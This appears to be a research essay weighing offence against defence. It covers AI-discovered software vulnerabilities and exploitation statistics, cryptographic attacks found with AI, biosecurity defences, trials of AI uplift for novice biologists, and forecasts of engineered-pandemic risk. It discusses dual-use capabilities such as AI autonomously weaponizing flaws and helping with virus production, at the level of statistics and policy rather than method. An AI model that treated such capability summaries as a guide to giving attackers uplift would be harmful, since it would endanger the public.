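Anthropic sells these models, so outside checks of its figures matter. The security firms it hired judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The dashboard is therefore better evidence that a backlog exists than of how dangerous the backlog is.

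Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had enough staff to keep up. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos had found 271 of those 423 flaws, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Most would still not be enough to take over the browser, because an attacker would also have to get through other layers of protection. SecurityWeek had earlier inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor, because the official advisory credited only three entries to Claude.

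### How often attackers use the flaws

A surge in known flaws does not necessarily lead to a surge in attacks. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists of flaws found with the help of AI and compared them with VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Attackers had used 14 of these 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, compared with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws in the first half of 2026.

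The two rates are not quite comparable. Garrity calculated the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue in those six months by the number of flaws published in the same period. But 148 of the 495 had been public for over a year, whereas the AI-found flaws were new. Excluding the older flaws lowers the overall rate to 1% at most. With only 14 cases, chance could easily explain the remaining difference, so the data give no good reason to think AI-found flaws are more or less dangerous than others.

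It is also too early to know how many of these bugs attackers will eventually use. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Glasswing began in April and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May, so none ran for the whole half-year.

Across all software, published flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while new additions to VulnCheck's catalogue rose by 10%. Tabarrok's claim that the balance in computer security is stable fits these figures better than predictions of a sudden collapse do. Garrity calls AI's impact so far "real but modest".

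Later reports are less reassuring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in late September, finds that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports from Google's data that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of AI-discovered flaws could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. By November, Google had seen an AI system turn flaws into real attacks by itself, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

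### Whether attackers are getting faster

In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use in attacks also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Half the flaws took longer than the median, which some news coverage wrongly called an average. The time bands in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the PDF edition of Garrity's report, show where the change came from. The table halves the apparent totals for 2025 to make the periods comparable.

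| First evidence of use | Average half-year in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1–31 days later | 40 | 75 |
| 32–365 days later | 114 | 156 |
| 1–2 years later | 46 | 56 |
| More than 2 years later | 114 | 92 |

Attackers used slightly fewer flaws before or on the day of publication, but many more during the following year. They may have become faster at turning public information into attacks, but the change could also be partly a side effect of the surge in new flaws. Suppose attackers use 100 flaws one month after publication and another 100 two years after, for an average delay of 12.5 months. If the number of new flaws then doubles, they use 200 new ones and still only 100 old ones. The average delay falls below nine months, although attackers are no faster with any particular flaw.

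Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports a much larger change. It counts from the release of the patch and uses the mean instead of the median. The figures below come from two Help Net Security articles, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Year | Mean time from patch to first use |
|---|---|
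| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

A negative figure means attacks began before the patch on average, but not necessarily for most flaws. If attackers use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days, but the median is still five days after. In Mandiant's sample for 2023, however, attackers did use most of the flaws, 97 out of 138, before a patch existed.

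VulnCheck's 80 days and Mandiant's −7 can therefore both be right. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting, which raises its median. Mandiant's 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include any first exploited several years later.

The companies also disagree about which flaws attackers have used. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 in its own catalogue and 82 in the US government's. Seventy-nine organisations supplied the earliest evidence for VulnCheck's entries, and a third of those entries concern software for running websites, which several specialist companies watch closely. Better monitoring can make attacks look more frequent or faster even if attackers have changed nothing.

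Fixing every software flaw would still leave attackers many other ways in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, among intrusions where Mandiant identified the starting point in 2025, 32% began with a software flaw, 11% with a fraudulent phone call and 6% with a fraudulent email. Fraudulent email was once a favourite method, but its share fell as automatic filters improved and attackers moved to the telephone.

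### Nine arguments for each side

These figures cover only parts of the contest. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects the main general arguments from earlier writing, nine for each side.

| Advantages for defenders | Advantages for attackers |
|---|---|
| They decide how their networks are built | They need only one success |
| They can recover from damage | They choose whom to strike |
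| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can add resources where they need them | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders' systems have to keep working reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacking risks escalation | Defenders have systematic weaknesses, which recur in a pattern |
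| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders have systemic weaknesses, which come from how systems depend on each other |

Two of these arguments are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Attackers need to succeed against only one of many targets, but they have to get through every defence at that target.

Firefox illustrates the advantage of choosing the design. Researchers had repeatedly found ways past one of its barriers, so Mozilla changed the design to block the whole approach rather than fixing each case separately. When Mozilla later used AI to search Firefox for vulnerabilities, it found in the logs many attempts to use the same approach that the new design had stopped.

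Two of the other advantages look weaker in Mandiant's data. Defenders are getting better at monitoring their own networks, and organisations first detected intrusions themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier. Yet the median time that intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Attacks have also become faster. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to another group, and the median time before this handoff fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

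Lohn concludes that AI will not help one side in every respect, because it strengthens some of these advantages and weakens others, though he considers his assessments preliminary. Relative cost, the usual measure of the offence–defence balance, is hard to apply here because published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million.

### Whether defenders have reached the turning point

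Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that further searching helps defenders once each side has found over half the flaws. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla similarly expects zero-days in well-structured programs to run out eventually because defenders will find them first.

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, but the overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws. If 10 are the same, each team has probably found about a tenth of the flaws, so the total is around 1,000. If 50 are the same, each has probably found about half, so the total is around 200. The turning point in the model comes when half of the flaws one side finds are already known to the other.

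The little evidence we have suggests that open-source software is well short of this point. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, compared with 202 fixed flaws in the ledger. If all 18 are among the 202, the overlap is about 9%. This comparison leaves out flaws that others had found but not yet patched, and it covers only other defenders, because nobody knows what attackers have found in secret. Teams that use similar AI tools will also tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the search look more complete than it is.

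The number of new flaws being found is not falling either. Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by about 3,000 between late May and early September, and by nearly 12,000 in the following two months. Anthropic was searching more projects with newer models, so the increase does not show that any one program has as many flaws left as before. Firefox would provide better evidence because Mozilla searches it continuously, so a sustained fall in discoveries would suggest that fewer flaws remain. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found them all, and some of those it had just fixed were 15 or 20 years old.

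Defenders also have to stop adding new flaws. Mozilla plans to use AI to check each change to Firefox as its programmers make it. If checks like this catch most new flaws before release, Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption of a fixed supply of flaws becomes more realistic. So far, the data neither confirm nor refute their prediction.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Installing patches faster gives attackers less time to use a flaw, but each patch changes a working system and may break it. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws, three times the previous record, set only a month earlier. At VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4%, attackers would use about nine of them. If an organisation could identify those nine in advance, it could take longer to test the other fixes, but it has to guess. The US government's cybersecurity agency recommends patching the most urgent flaws within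 three days.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that an internal network the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline on 17 November 2026. The agency blamed scheduled maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after urgent patching of PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had helped find the flaws in PHP.

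Other outages that month are weaker evidence. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 11 November, partly because of a defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer. Microsoft did not say whether the fix was related to security, and said that AI did not cause the outage. The US government and the companies found no evidence that the month's outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

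The same report quotes security researcher Justin Cappos, who thinks AI is not quite as good at writing patches as at exploiting flaws. If he is right, each improvement in finding flaws helps attackers more than defenders until AI gets better at writing patches that do not break anything.

### Encryption

Encryption gives defenders a much larger advantage than patching does. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. At a billion billion guesses a second, finding a 128-bit key would take about five trillion years on average. Ten more bits would make it take 1,024 times as long. For users, moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key in AES, the most widely used cipher, requires only about 40% more computation.

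Growth in computing power on both sides therefore favours the defender. If computers become a thousand times faster, adding ten bits to the key cancels out the attacker's gain and requires little extra computation from users.

This assumes that attackers have no shortcut, which mathematicians have not proved for any cipher in common use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a shortcut against HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack after 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing costs.

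The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. In the example above, going from 128 bits to 64 would shorten the search from five trillion years to about nine seconds. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it, so the discovery prevented harm.

Defenders have a smaller advantage with RSA, an older system whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that researchers using AI agents broke the public factoring record twice that month, raising it from 829 bits, where it had stood since 2020, to 862 and then 896. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large data centres could now break 1024-bit keys.

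Most systems that use RSA have already moved to keys of 2048 bits or more. Factoring a 2048-bit number takes roughly a billion times as much work as factoring a 1024-bit one, by the usual estimate for the best public method. But RSA keys have to grow much faster than AES keys to provide the same security. An RSA key needs about 3072 bits to match a 128-bit AES key and about 15360 bits to match a 256-bit one. A large enough quantum computer would defeat RSA at any practical key length, so cryptographers are developing replacements such as HAWK.

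Mathematically sound encryption also depends on correct code. One flaw Mythos found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to make a fake bank website look genuine without breaking the underlying cipher. The maintainers have fixed it, but users who have not installed the fix remain exposed.

### When the damage cannot be undone

Software defenders can withstand frequent losses because they can usually repair the damage. Victims restore their files from backups, and one patch can protect every copy of a program. Lohn notes that many writers regard the effects of cyberattacks as small and reversible, although this may understate the value of the information that attackers steal. Victims cannot make stolen information secret again, and a longer encryption key does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. Criminals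 who demand ransoms have also begun destroying backups, so that victims have to pay or rebuild.

Cyberattacks could in principle cause disasters, for example by disabling power or water supplies, but the data here mostly concern ordinary intrusions. The low rate at which flaws are exploited would not be reassuring if one successful attack were enough to end civilization. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 116 flaws on or before the day the flaws were made public. If each of these exploits had carried an independent 0.1% chance of ending civilization, the chance of catastrophe would have been 11% in those six months and about 90% over a decade at the same pace.

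The backlog of repairs is more relevant to existential risk. Software is unusually easy to repair, since a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of machines in a day. Yet maintainers fell thousands of fixes behind within a few months of getting a better way to find flaws. Where protection must be manufactured and delivered to people one at a time, finding dangers faster could leave defenders much further behind.

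## Disease control and engineered pathogens

Vaccines protect people slowly, because someone has to make every dose and get it to a person. Disease control is nevertheless the strongest historical case for protective technology. Infectious diseases killed about 797 of every 100,000 people in the United States in 1900, but only 36 in 1980. The rate had already fallen by almost two thirds by 1937, before penicillin and most modern vaccines, as cities cleaned up their water and people became better fed and housed. Antibiotics and vaccines then sped up the decline. After 1980 the rate rose again, reaching 63 in 1995, largely because of AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981.

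Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner had tested a vaccine in 1796, but the disease was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost only about $300 million, but it took 171 years after Jenner's test to organise vaccination on this scale. Smallpox is still the only human disease to have been eradicated. The last person to die of it, in 1978, worked in a building in Birmingham, England, where researchers were studying the virus.

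Vaccines have tended to arrive sooner after the discovery of a pathogen, with some large exceptions.

| Disease | Discovery of the cause | First vaccine | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 1908 | 1955 | 47 |
| Measles | 1954 | 1963 | 9 |
| Hepatitis B | 1965 | 1981 | 16 |
| Ebola | 1976 | 2019 | 43 |
| AIDS | 1983 | None | Over 40 so far |
| Covid-19 | 2020 | 2020 | Under 1 |

Before Covid-19, the fastest vaccine development took four years, for mumps in the 1960s (Agarwal and Gaule 2021, *What Drives Innovation?*). China shared the genetic sequence of the new virus on 12 January 2020. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of those 325 days. Earlier work on related viruses also gave researchers a head start, which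 they might not have with the next pathogen.

Millions of people died before a Covid-19 vaccine reached them. The WHO estimates that about 4.5 million more people than normal died in 2020, and another 10.4 million in 2021, when vaccines existed but were scarce in much of the world. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year of use, although John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated 2.5 million up to 2024.

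### Whether research follows danger

Clancy expects science to respond quickly if engineered pandemics become a serious threat, because funding at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has followed earlier dangers, including AIDS and the bioterrorism scare. No official policy requires this. Instead, lobbyists press legislators to fund research on particular diseases, and scientists and officials choose the projects they think matter most.

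The research response to a disease is usually less than proportional to its burden. Agarwal and Gaule compared 75 groups of diseases and found that one with a hundred times the burden attracts only about ten times as many clinical trials. They measured burden by deaths, weighted by national income, so a death in a poor country counts for less. Covid-19 was an exception, with 7 to 20 times as many trials as its burden would predict. The published version, Agarwal and Gaule (2022), gives a wider range of 4 to 26 times. The total number of new trials rose by 38% in 2020, so most of this effort did not come at the expense of other diseases.

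Public institutions ran 70% of the Covid-19 trials, compared with about 60% of all trials the year before. But officials at the US Food and Drug Administration found that only about 5% of the treatment groups in Covid-19 drug trials were in studies that were randomised and large enough to give a clear answer.

Interest in preparing for the next pandemic can also fade within a few years. In January 2026, the director of the NIH outlined plans to shift its infectious disease institute, NIAID, from biodefence to diseases that affect Americans today, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*. NIAID's budget request, *Congressional Justification FY 2027*, would cut spending on outside research into biodefence and emerging diseases by 32%, from $1,946 million in 2025 to $1,325 million in 2027. Congress can reject the request, but it suggests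 that research spending follows recent harm more closely than future danger.

Clancy thinks the response would be fastest after a "warning shot", an engineered pandemic that humanity survives. He may well be right, but then the defences would depend on the first serious attack being survivable.

### What changes when there is an attacker

Smallpox could not adapt to the eradication campaign, but an attacker can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines do not cover and release it when nobody is prepared. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that attackers have a further advantage in biology because pathogens spread by themselves, while defenders have to detect them and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless defenders do this extremely quickly, much of the damage will already have occurred.

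Biological attacks have been rare so far. In 1984, members of a religious cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Clancy appears to count one biological attack worldwide from 2013 to 2022. Amodei says neither the anthrax letters nor the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability. States have done worse. The Japanese army used biological weapons in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Estimates of the dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

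Such a short record is weak evidence of how often attacks happen. If they happen at random, one attack in ten years is consistent with a rate of anything from about one every four centuries to one every two years. Eighty years without a deliberate pandemic are no more informative than eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe. Both inferences also assume that the danger has stayed the same, which people worried about biotechnology deny.

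Their main reason is that a lack of skill has been the obstacle to making biological weapons. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that weapons programmes struggled more with the difficulty of biological research than with getting materials. Amodei argues that the people able to make a biological weapon have therefore rarely been the ones who wanted to, because somebody with the training usually has a promising career and a lot to lose. If 10,000 people have the ability and one in ten million of them would use it, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If technology extended the ability to 100 million ordinary people, of whom one in a million would use it, the expected number would be 100. All four inputs are invented, but they show how the risk could rise both because more people have the ability and because the newcomers may be more likely, on average, to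 use it.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that violent people may not want to use a weapon that could infect them, cannot be aimed at particular victims, and takes months of patient work. He considers this weak protection, since motives can change and some terrorists are very patient.

### Trials of whether AI helps novices

If skill is the obstacle, it matters whether AI can supply it. The largest public test of this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work, without instruction, through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off.

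Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI tended to get further before they stopped. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it does not rule out a doubling. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements from the same period suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

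AI helped much more with desk work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. One model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

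One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work needs manual skill that people cannot get from text, and another is that the AI gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found a lot of bad advice. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had planned the work correctly but only 12 of them (21%) had carried it out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that at most 29 had a workable plan, which raises the success rate at the practical stage to as much as 41%. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

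The trial therefore shows little about current models, and its most reassuring interpretation, that AI cannot lower the barrier of hands-on skill, looks weaker than it did in February. Hands-on skill is still something of a barrier, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed anyway, but automation may lower it further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. People still set up and repair the equipment, and nobody has shown that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

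Even if AI greatly improves people's laboratory skills, the risk of a human-caused outbreak might rise by less than those skills do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a trial of AI help with wet lab work with twice the likelihood of such an outbreak.

### The main defences

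Defences differ in whether people have to know what the pathogen is before they can use them. The costs below are rough.

| Defence | Use against an unknown pathogen | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing wastewater | Yes, if laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample | About $125 million a year for the US system, which mostly looks for known pathogens |
| Respirators | Yes, if it spreads through the air | About $1 for a disposable one, $20–50 for a reusable one |
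| Air filters and far-ultraviolet lamps | Yes, if it spreads through the air | $100–300 for a portable filter, several hundred dollars or more for a lamp |
| Faster vaccines | Only after scientists have identified it | About $18 billion for the US Covid-19 programme |
| Screening DNA orders | Limited, because most screening compares orders with known threats | Low, since free software exists, but staff have to check suspicious orders |

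**Wastewater.** Infected people shed traces of many pathogens into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. In 2022, routine testing found poliovirus in London's sewage when doctors had found no cases, and health officials offered children extra vaccine doses. A completely new pathogen is harder to find because it makes up a tiny part of what is in a sewer. Early warning helps only if officials act on it, but acting early matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, acting two weeks sooner means about one-seventh as many people are infected when the response starts.

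**Respirators.** A disposable N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of airborne particles of any kind when it fits properly, but it is hard to get people to wear one. In a large randomised trial in Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, not respirators, and people would presumably take more care with a deadlier disease.

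Respirators matter particularly for existential risk because preventing extinction does not require protecting everybody. A society may survive a terrible pandemic if the people who run its farms, power stations and water supply can keep working. Giving a $40 reusable respirator to each of 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. That is about a third of what the United States spent on its North Dakota missile defence site, even before adjusting for inflation.

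**Indoor air.** Filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate the microbes in them. If a room's ventilation replaces the air twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of four more changes, the concentration of airborne pathogens eventually falls by two thirds. Filtering does much less to protect somebody standing face to face with an infected person. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength than the light from older germicidal lamps and barely penetrates skin, so it can be used while people are in the room. In a room-sized test chamber, it cut airborne bacteria by about 98%. There is still little evidence that it prevents infections in real buildings, and the lamps produce some ozone, which is harmful to breathe.

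The older lamps have been studied for longer. During a measles outbreak in Philadelphia schools in 1941, about an eighth of susceptible pupils in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with more than half in classrooms without them. Later school trials were disappointing, probably because the children also mixed in places without lamps, such as school buses. Garfinkel and Dafoe's saturation condition is hard to meet here because, although one lamp is cheap, there are a great many rooms.

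Imperfect measures can still stop an outbreak if enough people use several of them. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If clean air halves transmission and respirators cut the rest by 40%, the number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. If each infected person would infect six others, the same measures reduce the number only to 1.8, so the outbreak keeps growing, though much more slowly.

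**Vaccines.** The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. For Covid-19, that deadline would have fallen on 21 April 2020, when the official death toll was about 180,000. The toll was about 1.5 million when Britain authorised the first vaccine. But an outbreak that doubles every five days can grow a millionfold in 100 days, from 1,000 infections to a billion. If respirators, clean air and staying at home stretched the doubling time to 20 days, 1,000 infections would grow to 32,000. Even a very fast vaccine therefore depends on other defences to slow the spread, both during the 100 days and afterwards, while people make and deliver billions of doses.

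**DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for DNA from dangerous pathogens. Screening is the only one of these defences that acts before an attack, but it does nothing about natural outbreaks. Amodei reports that 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order from MIT researchers that they should have caught, and that no US federal law required them to screen. This is more a policy failure than a technological one, and it would be comparatively cheap to fix.

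### Whether defence can catch up

Amodei supports all of these measures but expects little from defences against a pathogen once it is spreading. He concedes that future technology might shift the balance towards defence. Until then, he wants to rely mainly on prevention, including safeguards that stop AI models from helping people make weapons. The software that detects and blocks dangerous answers accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Competitors can save money by leaving out such software, so he thinks governments may have to require it.

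OpenAI, one of those competitors, puts more emphasis on building defences. Its action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, sets the goal that AI should strengthen society's resilience faster than it increases risk. In May 2026, the company launched a programme to pursue this goal, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for biological research, to build tools for tasks such as early detection and pandemic planning. It also gives access to selected US government bodies and allies that work on public health or biodefence.

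The first partners are working on several of the defences above. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing screening based on what a piece of DNA would do, which could catch designs missing from lists of known threats. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working on treatments and vaccines, and CEPI will use the model in its 100-day effort. The announcement describes only aims and plans, so it is evidence of investment in defence but not yet of better protection.

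Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect threats earlier and speed up vaccines, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The public money is about a fifth of the cut that the US infectious disease institute has requested for biodefence and emerging diseases, although the British figure is a total and the US figure is for a single year.

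The Course Correct, a newsletter, calls some biological defences promising but warns that protection can have unexpected effects on rival states. In its example, a country has never used its contagious weapons because the disease would spread back across the border. Its neighbour then builds impenetrable walls to keep out invaders. The walls would also keep the disease in, so a biological attack becomes more attractive. Real borders are never that tight, but the example is a fair objection to the assumption that every defensive technology makes everyone safer.

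Amodei's asymmetry is most convincing for vaccines and treatments, which people can deploy only after an attack has begun. It applies much less to air filters already running or respirators already stored, because they work even if nobody has identified the pathogen. These defences use mostly existing technology, and their main disadvantage is that people have to pay for them before an attack happens.

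## What forecasters expect

How much people should spend on protection before a biological attack depends partly on how likely one is. There have been too few to estimate the likelihood from past attacks, so researchers have asked people for their own estimates. The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

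### The 2022 tournament

The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters, who had a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, and 80 experts on existential risk or on particular dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions with others from their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts. Finally, they saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams. They could revise their answers at each stage, and Clancy reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

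The year 2100 is too far away to offer prizes for accurate forecasts about it, and no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer.

The tournament was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce agreed estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For extinction caused by an engineered pathogen, the medians were 0.01% and 1%.

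Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarises the teams' arguments about disease. Most teams put the historical chance of a natural pandemic killing over 1% of humanity at about 0.3% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. But the median forecasts were about 4% for superforecasters and 8% for experts, so both groups apparently thought medicine and public health had made people much safer. They were less confident about engineered pathogens. Several forecasters thought it would be easier to create one than to defend against it, though many doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they could not aim.

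### Yearly rates for an engineered pandemic

Clancy converted the answers about engineered pandemics into yearly rates, to see whether forecasters expected the danger to rise.

| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, by 2030 | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| Median forecast, by 2050 | 8% | 1.5% |
| Median forecast, by 2100 | 10.25% | 4% |
| Implied yearly rate, 2023–2030 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
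| Implied yearly rate, 2030–2050 | 0.41% | 0.06% |
| Implied yearly rate, 2050–2100 | 0.13% | 0.05% |

The rates apply to a world that AI has not transformed and no other catastrophe has ended. Clancy inferred from answers to other questions that experts saw about a 30% chance that either would happen by 2100, and superforecasters less than 4%. He assumed that no engineered pandemic would happen in those cases, so he divided the experts' 10.25% forecast for 2100 by the remaining 70% to get 14.6%. The same adjustment raises their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 to 1.26% and 9.06%.

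He then assumed a constant rate within each period. The experts' forecasts imply that the chance of getting from 2030 to 2050 without such a pandemic is 0.9094 ÷ 0.9874, or 0.921. The twentieth root of 0.921 is 0.9959, which means a risk of 0.41% a year.

The adjustment is too large, because a pandemic could happen in 2060 and AI could still transform the world in 2080. Allowing for this lowers the experts' rate after 2050 from 0.13% to about 0.06%, which makes the expected fall steeper. The adjustment also combines AI experts' median forecasts about AI with biology specialists' median forecasts about pandemics.

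Both groups' answers imply that risk will rise and then fall, as on an existential risk Kuznets curve, but this is weak evidence for such a curve. The changes are much smaller than the disagreement within each group, and the superforecasters' fall is tiny. Before any adjustment, the experts' answers about natural pandemics also imply that risk will rise and then fall, from 0.14% a year to 0.21% and then 0.07%. The experts may have had reasons to expect this, but people may also fail to raise their estimates enough when a question covers a longer period, which would produce an apparent fall after 2050 for almost any danger.

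### When faster science would do more harm than good

Clancy uses these forecasts to judge whether speeding up science is worth the risk. His model compares the benefits of an extra year of science with the harm from entering a period of more dangerous bioengineering a year sooner.

If engineered pandemics could kill people but never end civilization, faster science would be worthwhile under either group's forecasts. The experts' answers imply that the dangerous period would raise each person's risk of death by 0.0385% a year, similar to repeating the Covid-19 death toll of 2021 about every three years. In the model, the benefits of science outweigh the harm until the added risk reaches about 0.13% a year.

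Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy the value of the long-run future. Clancy assumes nobody could engineer an extinction-causing pathogen before about 2037, and spreads each group's estimate evenly over the years from then to 2100. This gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.023% for the experts and 0.00016% for the superforecasters.

He measures the value of the future in years of present welfare, where one year is the wellbeing of everyone alive today for a year. Using the experts' figures, an extra year of science is worth at least 0.02 years of present welfare, or about eight days. A 0.023% chance of losing a future worth 95 years would cancel this out, since 0.00023 × 95 is about 0.02. If the future is worth more than 95 years, faster science does more harm than good.

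| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly extinction risk in the dangerous period | 0.023% | 0.00016% |
| Value of an extra year of science, in years of present welfare | 0.02–0.11 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Value of the future above which faster science is harmful | About 100–500 years | About 20,000–100,000 years |

The ranges come from two models of how better health affects the future population. Clancy prefers the model with the lower thresholds because its population forecasts are more realistic. Someone who expects humanity to last another 1,000 years at its present size and income would oppose faster science if they used the experts' figures, but support it if they used the superforecasters'.

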